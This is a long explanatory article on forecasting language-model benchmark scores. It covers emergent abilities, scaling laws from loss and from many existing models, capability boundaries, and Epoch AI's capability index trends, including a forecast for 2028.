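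Word-in-Context, part of SuperGLUE, is a pure test of context-sensitivity. The model is given two sentences that share a word and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For "The plumber replaced the seal" and "The seal slid off the rock", the answer is no. Guessing scores 50%. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 scored no better than guessing at any size, even the largest, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Its developers suspected the cause was that GPT-3 processes text in one direction only, and they suggested training a model of similar size that processes it in both. Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more compute, scored at the guessing level too. The largest version of PaLM also processes text in one direction only, but it was trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute and scored clearly above 50%, so more scale was enough to beat guessing.

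A curve fitted to GPT-3's results on this test would have been flat. The experts who looked for an explanation also got it wrong, although their guess was reasonable at the time.

The main reply is that many jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks sudden on a graph. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden, because a hundred items are too few to reveal an improvement from one success in a thousand to one in two hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several studies that traced apparent jumps to the metric or to a lack of test items. Wei and colleagues had themselves found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved among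 small models whose scores barely moved.

This doesn't account for the results on Word-in-Context, where each answer is yes or no, so there is no partial credit to restore. Wei and colleagues made this point about classification tasks in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric.

The multiple-choice calculation suggests why a smoother metric can mislead here. A model might learn only that the answer to such a question is "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to the right answer might then rise from 0.02 to 0.5, and its loss on that answer would fall from 3.9 to 0.69. But the model would still be guessing, and would have learned nothing about word meanings, which the test is supposed to measure.

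So the critics are right about some tasks and Wei and colleagues about others. But Wei and colleagues also note that their loss curves don't show at what scale the score will jump, which matters more for forecasting. There is some evidence of a threshold. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and others concluded in a 2024 study that scores become predictable only after the training loss falls below a certain value. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a score at the guessing level whether the ability is close or far off. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored at that level on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and the scores didn't indicate which tasks would improve next.

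### Eighteen tasks out of 46

To estimate how common irregular behaviour is, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined results that Gadre and others had published in 2024 to support the idea that scores follow loss. Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and stayed close to the fitted formula. On the rest, scores jumped, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or were too noisy to extrapolate. On a few, larger models did worse, which is known as inverse scaling and also occurs on some questions with negation. The 46 tasks included well-known ones such as BoolQ and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

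The 39% figure depends on what counts as a failure and on which models are tested. A clean S-curve counts as a failure, on the grounds that nobody could have extrapolated it in advance. Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared Gadre's results with a second group's on the ten tasks both had used, and found different trends on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of results and improved cleanly in the other, perhaps partly because the two groups offered different numbers of answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend among the second group's models, which all had a billion weights or fewer, because their losses were too close together. A trend appeared over the wider range of losses in Gadre's results. More data would therefore remove some of the irregularity, but forecasters rarely know in advance which part.

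Their other, more awkward finding is that the choice of validation text can change which models score better at a given loss. Researchers who compare models trained on different collections of text have to measure loss on some common text, and there is no obviously right choice. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using scores on CoQA, a test that asks a series of conversational questions about a passage. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored better when loss was measured on C4's web text, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on computer code.

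A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little. A model trained on RedPajama gets a low loss on code partly because it has trained on code, which doesn't help it follow a conversation, so a C4 model with the same loss on code is probably better at understanding language. Whatever the reason, forecasters using the two different validation texts would have recommended opposite training data.

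### Better predictions from small models

One answer to these problems is to forecast averages. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's group conceded that single tasks can be hard to predict but found much clearer trends across dozens of tasks together. Finnveden and Epoch AI found the same. Averaging dilutes a jump on any one task, and surprises in opposite directions partly cancel. But an average doesn't forecast any particular ability. PaLM was on trend overall but below trend on pronouns, so the average would have misled someone who wanted to know about pronouns.

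Another approach replaces general loss with loss on the task. Developers train a "ladder" of small models, each bigger than the last, and measure how well each one predicts the test's correct answers. They extrapolate this task loss to the size of the planned model, then convert it into a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho mention Meta's Llama 3 and a 2024 paper by Bhagia and others as examples of this approach. The choice of validation text no longer matters, because the test supplies the text. But this loss still ignores the wrong options, so the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified remains.

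Small models may also be better for fitting scaling laws than their reputation suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with such laws to poor tuning of the settings that developers choose for each training run, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. They fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they could not make out a law at all. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

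This happens because small models are harder to tune. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A careless search therefore raises the loss of the smallest models most, which bends the curve. This could explain some of the disorder in older results, but the experiment measured loss and used tiny models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when the law is extrapolated far.

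They also suggest when loss can stand in for ability, citing a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others. The study found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities when their training data are the same, even if they differ in size, settings, design and how they split text into tokens. This fits the CoQA reversal, which appeared when the training data differed.

The finding makes loss much more useful to a developer who is choosing between two designs and plans to keep the data fixed. It helps outside forecasters less, because developers change their data from one generation to the next and seldom publish the details. Knowing that two models with equal loss will get equal scores also doesn't tell anyone what the score will be at a loss that no model has reached. Some forecasters therefore skip loss and work directly from compute, for example by estimating a capability boundary,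 the score that nearly all models with a given amount of compute stay below.

### Gains that loss leaves out

Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate the loss of leading commercial models, as Finnveden did for PaLM. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress.

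*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss over time, using data from 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong within months.

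The implications for reading are uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code. In the CoQA reversal, loss on code was a misleading guide to how well models handle conversation. If OpenAI has been adding more or better code to its training data, some of the acceleration may have little to do with language. A curve over time also can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, and the two would call for different forecasts.

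*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several weaknesses of the yardstick that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies and are only distantly related to the evaluations that people act on. Nobody knows the value of the floor, the constant $E$ in the scaling law. Loss also does not reflect advances outside pretraining.

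For predicting scores, the most important weakness of training loss is that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, while their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A curve that predicts scores from loss would have given both models about the same score.

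Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those trained to reason before answering, a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, kept rising even when the underlying pretrained model's loss stayed the same. It rose 52% as fast as the index of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a loss-to-score curve fitted to one year's models will underpredict the next year's scores. The index covers many kinds of test, so the effect on reading alone could be larger or smaller.

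## Predicting scores from the results of many existing models

Most people who want to forecast test scores can't train a series of small models of increasing size, and developers seldom publish the loss of large ones. But thousands of test results are public. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to fit a scaling law to these results without training any new models.

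The obvious approach is to plot models' scores against their training compute, but a family of models, which a developer builds in several sizes from the same design and data, usually supplies only three to five points. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to two families, and for each family the extrapolation was good on one task and bad on another.

Pooling model families gives more data points, but families differ greatly in how well they score for a given amount of compute. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, took about 17 times as much compute to train as the much smaller Phi-2, yet it scored 31% on MMLU and Phi-2 scored 58%. Part of that gap arises because other models generated some of Phi-2's training text, and Phi-2's total doesn't include the compute they used.

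### From a table of scores to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues started with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, a multilingual set of Winograd sentences, and tests of school science, school mathematics, truthfulness and programming. None of the models had been through post-training.

They then used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to three numbers per model. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, then the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first combination is roughly an average of all eight scores and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97% of the variation.

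Within a family, each factor rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$F = u_f + v_f \log_{10} C$$

Here $F$ is the factor, $C$ is training compute, and $u_f$ and $v_f$ are constants for family $f$. A family with a large $v_f$ gains a lot from each tenfold increase in compute. The line explains more than 90% of the variation within a family for the first factor, but fits the other two less closely.

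The last step is a logistic curve from the factors to the score $y$ on whatever task the forecaster cares about:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1F_1+w_2F_2+w_3F_3)}}$$

The weights $w$ are the same for every family, so the method assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the three factors. It also assumes that two models with the same factors will get the same score, regardless of how each model acquired them.

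To put all the models on one axis, Ruan and colleagues asked how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each of them. For a BIG-Bench task that involves answering questions in Persian, they published this formula, with the Llama 2 equivalent $\bar{C}$ in units of $10^{21}$ FLOP:

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = 2.32\log_{10}\bar{C} - 8.43$$

Training the smallest Llama 2 model took $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so $\bar{C}$ is 84 and the predicted score is about 2%. The formula gives 16% for ten times that compute and 66% for a hundred times. Someone who looked only at the weak models' scores would barely notice that the curve was already rising.

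### Tests on stronger and later models

For their main back-test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: the Persian questions, unscrambling words, subtraction and multiplication. Predictions from the three factors were far more accurate than predictions from compute. Many of the weaker models were already close to perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues made that test harder by fitting only to models below a quarter of the usual compute limit.

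They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The predictions for the four tasks held up, but those for school mathematics problems answered without written-out reasoning were somewhat off. The back-test curve for transcribing words into phonetic symbols was also somewhat off, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

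This is better evidence than most forecasting methods have, but it doesn't show that anyone could have said in May how good September's models would be. To predict a strong model's score on the Persian task, the method needs that model's scores on the eight standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues fixed the formulas in advance, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards, but the inputs became available only once the new models existed. The test shows that a model's results on common benchmarks are a good guide to its results on a less common one. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues added a clarification that their predictions rest on benchmark scores and not on compute.

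Predicting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet requires the earlier step, from compute to factors, which depends on $u_f$ and $v_f$. For a new family, these values are unknown. Later methods try to fill this gap. *Sloth* (2024) predicts the scores of hypothetical models from their number of weights and amount of training text, through skills estimated from many families at once. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes differences between families in its formula.

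The method works for closed models whose benchmark scores are public, even if their compute is unknown. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many steps, from the results of weaker models alone. The predictions were close, but they were tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only on GPT-4 for the other.

There is little direct evidence about precision or context-sensitivity. When Ruan and colleagues extended their tests to newer benchmarks, they left out the two that were closest to testing exact reading and combining information across a text. These were IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story. The available base models did too poorly on both for a useful test.

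The method also depends on a nearly complete table. The main table was missing less than 1% of its scores, but developers now report different tests for different models. The table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) is 76.7% empty, and some of its benchmarks have scores for only two models. A curve with four constants can't be fitted to two points, so a forecaster first has to estimate most of the table, and errors in those estimates carry over into the forecast.

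### Capability boundaries

Ruan and colleagues mostly studied base models, but people use post-trained models, and two of these built on the same base can get very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high post-trained models can score for a given amount of pretraining compute.

Zhang and colleagues didn't simply take the best score at each level of compute, because a single outlier could determine it. One post-trained version of a Llama model with a billion weights scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the hardest BIG-Bench tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%. The outlier has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that somebody tuned it to the tests, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this. The best score also tends to rise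 when more people submit models, even if the typical model is no better.

Their capability boundary is instead the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute don't exceed. They describe it with a logistic curve:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a+\beta z), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $q$ is the boundary score, between 0 and 1, and $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute in FLOP. The curve starts at $y_0$ for very small models and levels off at $y_0+L$, so $L$ is the height of the rise, not the training loss. The constant $\beta$, which can't be negative, sets how steep the rise is. The constants $a$ and $\beta$ together set where the rise happens, with its halfway point at $z=-a/\beta$. If $\beta$ were 2, ten times more compute would take a model from the halfway point to 88% of the rise.

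Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve using a penalty that counts a score above it about 49 times as much as a score the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of scores lie above it, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle of the points.

Most of their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models' scores on the same six benchmarks, run under the same conditions. They divided its models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025, when the leaderboard closed. They also tested about 2,400 other open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The boundaries below are for $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, slightly more than was used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

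| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Did it hold for the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.83 | Drifted somewhat |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mixture of difficult tasks | 0.70 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 0.56 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.54 | Drifted most |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.54 | Yes |
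| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the boundary as the score a competent team can expect to reach. That is generous, since by definition almost all the models in the data scored at or below it. It may still be reasonable if many of those models came from hobbyists who were not trying to do well on these tests.

### What held and what drifted

Zhang and colleagues tested whether boundaries last by fitting each one to the models of one period and measuring the share of the next period's models that stayed below it. The target was 98%, and the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR.

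The result is good evidence that the boundaries on these four tests didn't move up much, but weaker evidence that they were accurate. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a boundary far above every new model's score would also be within 2 points of the target. The penalty used for fitting was stable too, but it rises very little when a curve is too high. Taking compute into account also helped less than one might expect. Across all six tests, the logistic boundary missed its target coverage by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

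More of the newer models than expected scored above the old boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. On both benchmarks, this was clearest in the earliest comparison. In a separate analysis by number of weights, the boundary for a 13-billion-weight model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro increase may still be consistent with the stable boundary on that benchmark, because developers have trained models of a given size on more and more text, which takes more compute.

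Post-training helps most on IFEval and MATH Level 5, the two tests that drifted. Base models score far below the boundary on both, but already score close to it on MMLU-Pro. So a forecast of how well models will follow exact instructions has to allow for improvements in post-training, as Ivanov's results for open reasoning models also suggest.

A more serious limit of the tests over time is that Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only over the range of compute that both covered. They therefore tested whether the next quarter's models would stay below the curve at sizes already covered, not whether the curve extends to models larger than any it was fitted to. Developers and regulators mostly want to know the latter, and Epoch AI's back-tests suggest that errors grow as forecasts extrapolate further.

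The other limit is that the main data all come from open-weight models. The best scores of the newly tested models up to March 2026 were still below the boundaries estimated from the leaderboard, except on MATH Level 5. But most of the new models that Zhang and colleagues list by family have 34 billion weights or fewer. Their check on closed models was small and included no reading test. In that check, scores on graduate-level science rose with compute, while scores on two mathematics tests showed no pattern.

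Choosing a logistic curve seems less of a problem, because a more flexible rising curve did no better on later models. But other shapes matter when predicting a single model's score on a single task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The network needs a model's losses on individual tokens and its scores from earlier in training, which outsiders can get only for some open models.

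### Separating size from ability

Zhang and colleagues also compressed the six benchmarks into factors, and only the first rose clearly with compute. If that is right, compute can predict how good a model will be in general but not whether it will be better at following a story than at mathematics.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the first factor isn't really an ability at all. Larger models do better on almost everything, so a method that looks for whatever varies most will largely rediscover size. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

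$$F_k = b_k \log n + r_k, \qquad y' = \lambda_1F_1+\dots+\lambda_5F_5+e$$

$F_k$ is one of five capabilities, $n$ is the model's number of weights, and $b_k$ is how much the capability grows with size. $r_k$ is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain, such as the effect of better training data. On the right, $y'$ is a test score after a transformation that undoes the logistic curve, and each $\lambda$ is how much the test depends on one capability. The error $e$ is specific to that test. If an odd answer format lowers models' scores on a test, $e$ can account for the effect. Ruan and colleagues' method has no such term, so the format would distort the estimated factors.

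Kearns compared the methods on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the task's scores using the lowest 80% of the scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the factors from principal component analysis, and 3.561 for size alone.

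The structured model had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one task, working out when events could have happened. The two methods had similar errors on the tasks closest to context-sensitivity: 0.608 and 0.680 for deciding what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and 0.528 and 0.527 for recognising sarcasm. Both were much more accurate on these tasks than predictions from model size, so a model's other results help predict how well it handles context.

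The evidence that size causes the dominant factor is also mixed. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns got almost the same split from a version with the logistic transformation but without size, so the transformation probably explains most of the difference between the two analyses. Adding size did improve the fit by two standard measures that penalise extra complexity.

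The three large capabilities grow at different model sizes, which could help forecasters. The first appears in fairly small models and matters most for counting objects and parsing simple expressions. The second comes in larger models and matters for sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and matters for tracking objects that change hands repeatedly. Forecasting these tasks from one general score would miss the differences in timing.

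However, the number of weights is a crude measure of scale. Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model is barely larger than the smallest Llama 2, but it was trained on over seven times as much text and scored 66% on MMLU, against 44%. In the structured model, that whole difference has to come from something other than size. Kearns also held out the highest scores rather than the latest models, so the comparison doesn't test forecasting over time.

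Forecasters often don't know the size or compute of the leading closed models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) instead uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. This method came second among those compared in back-tests.

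## Extrapolating a combined capability index over time

Elo ratings have no ceiling, so forecasters can extend a trend in them indefinitely. But the ratings depend on people's votes, and people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with how well the model interpreted the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a rating from benchmark scores alone, without using votes or training compute. Its method can compare models from different years that were never tested on the same benchmark.

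### Joining tests from different years

The method assumes that a model's score $s$ on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

$$s = \sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Vania and colleagues used a similar formula for individual questions, with an extra term for lucky guesses.

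Models scored on several tests make it possible to place those tests on a common scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An older model scores 88% on the easier test, which puts its capability at 2. It scores 27% on the harder test, which puts that test's difficulty at 3. A newer model that scores 73% on the harder test then has a capability of 4. The newer model was never run on the easier test, but the formula gives it an expected score of 98%.

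Real data contain many such links, and they disagree slightly. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that minimized the squared errors. A complete table would hold about five times as many scores, so the method can handle gaps that Ruan and colleagues' method could not. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, so the data cover only the flat start of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the benchmarks' difficulty.

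Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale of the index. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit of the scale using WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, by giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 has an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, the same as guessing at random, because each item has two options. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks gave very similar results.

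### Steady progress on a test that is getting easy

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. With WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, the expected scores are simply $\sigma(1.60)$, or 83%, and $\sigma(2.65)$, or 93%. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. One more year at that rate adds less and less to the WinoGrande score:

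| Starting capability | Expected score | Expected score a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (GPT-4) | 83.2% | 89.6% | 6.4 points |
| 2.65 (GPT-5) | 93.4% | 96.1% | 2.7 points |
| 3.20 | 96.1% | 97.7% | 1.6 points |

Progress here seems to slow to a quarter of its earlier speed, just as progress on MMLU seemed to slow after GPT-4. The error rate is less misleading here because it falls by roughly 40% each time.

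GPT-4's reported score on WinoGrande was 87.5%, compared with the expected 83%. Judged by that score alone, its capability would be 1.95 instead of 1.60, a difference of almost eight months of progress. The gap arises partly because a single capability number has to fit all the tests a model took. The formula also lets scores fall to zero, whereas guessing on WinoGrande gives 50%. The prediction for GPT-5 is harder to check because developers now publish few results on reading tests. The human score of 94% corresponds to a capability of 2.75, slightly above GPT-5's, but this comparison covers only the ability to resolve pronouns.

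The formula does reasonably well where there is enough data. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts on average for 81% of the variation between models.

### The forecast for 2028

The trend of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) comes from models that set a record when they appeared. It doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, and the median trend was 0.54.

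Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, or roughly three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The WinoGrande score would rise from 93% to 99%, which is too close to the maximum score to be a very useful forecast. On a hypothetical test with the same slope but a difficulty of 3.5, the score would rise from 30% to 71%. The same capability forecast can therefore imply a large or small gain in reading scores, depending on how hard the test is.

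A straight line also leaves out the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues made a rough attempt to separate them using three generations of Meta's Llama models. On average, ten times more training compute added about 0.39 units. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, although the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If compute stopped growing, the trend might slow to about half its current rate. It could also steepen, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research.

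In a back-test, Ho and colleagues extended the line from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that month, and every later record-setting model was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date as a worst case, so the back-test measures the method's error at a turning point, and its usual error may well be smaller.

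Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year. A forecast based on that trend would have been even further below the actual values after September 2024, and it gives about 3.8 units for 2028.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint chosen by the program. The slope rose 1.95-fold at the break in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

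In simulated histories where progress doubled in speed, the same detector usually took two to three months to register the change. It also signaled a change in 38% of the histories in which nothing had changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions. With so many false alarms, a result near the threshold is weak evidence on its own.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later strengthened the case by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted new results. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the exercise, which is close to what a forecaster does in practice. On three of the four capability measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

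Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. The fourth measure, from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI now publishes a continually updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the 2025 paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 points on the index, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The conversion is fairly accurate for other models. It gives 125 for GPT-4 and 137 for GPT-4.5, and the index had them at 126 and 138 in September 2026.

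At that time, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for conventional models. Part of the difference is due to GPT-4, which topped the index from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it by only 0.3 points in February 2024. No model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the twelve months after Claude 3 Opus took the lead, the best conventional model's score rose by 11 points, not far below the reasoning models' pace. This may be why the detector placed the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points in either direction, so the 6-point figure is an unreliable baseline.

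Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. Extending the 2025 trend from GPT-5 gives between 166 and 167 for that date, so the score came about seven months earlier than that trend predicted. Epoch AI's trend from September gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, which puts the new record at the top of the interval.

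Some of the excess may come from changes to the scale. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch added seven benchmarks in mid-2026 and adopted a new statistical method that autumn. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the method to give better estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that it changes scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

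Individual models' scores moved by more than that over the autumn. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by 11 November. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 in the same analysis to 166 in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it level with Gemini 4 Argon. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift of two or three points, the comparable figure is about 171 or 172, which is still ahead of both trends but well inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they also call the score just one data point, which seems right.

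The 2028 forecast of 4.4 units converts to about 192 points. At 14 points a year, the index would reach that level in the first half of 2028, some months earlier than forecast. So far the 2025 extrapolation has been slightly too low, as the September 2024 one was.

### What the index says about language

About six of the benchmarks in the 2025 paper mainly test reading: SuperGLUE, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ANLI, LAMBADA (which asks for the last word of a passage) and Fiction.LiveBench (which asks questions about long stories). All but Fiction.LiveBench date from 2019 or earlier. The old tests help to place old models, but they are too easy for today's best. Differences among current models therefore come mostly from mathematics, programming and tasks that require a model to act. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI has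 separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but these don't help to forecast progress in reading.

The choice of tests can change the apparent trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and more tasks that require a model to act. A version built from reading tests might show a different trend from both.

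A single number also hides uneven skills. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, but it had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Astra's six-point gap amounts to about five months of progress at the current rate. A model's exact reading could lag its mathematics by as much or more without any sign of it in the index. (Models with equal index scores can also differ in how well they do real work.)

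It is also unclear whether progress in language understanding accelerated. Epoch AI cautions that the measures that sped up are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Some kinds of precision are also easy to check, such as whether a summary has exactly three sentences. It is harder for a program to check whether a model understood "My train leaves in ten minutes" as a refusal. Recent training may therefore have improved precision more than context-sensitivity, but the index can't confirm this.

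Ho and colleagues advise anyone forecasting a single benchmark to check first whether one number describes the models well enough. If it doesn't, they suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

### Four axes, or a sequence of records

One response to uneven skills is to give each model four capabilities. A version of the index built in August 2026 does this with the formula

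$$s = g + (1-g)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k C_k - d\right)$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing, $C_k$ is the model's capability on axis $k$, $a_k$ is how much the test depends on that capability, and $d$ sets the difficulty. Its developers named the axes after the tests that depend on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that require a model to act, and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one axis.

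But estimating four capabilities takes more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different axes. The developers got consistent axes only after assuming, among other things, that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. This is plausible, but it builds some progress into the data that a forecaster then extrapolates.

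The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. This is doubtful for exact reading, since strength in chemistry won't make up for missing a "not". The developers tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but the fitting program never reached a stable answer.

For language, the biggest gap is on the fourth axis, which includes BoolQ and similar tests. Nobody had run the eight tests that define this axis most clearly on any model released after mid-2024. The developers forecast the other three axes but not this one, which is the closest to ordinary reading.

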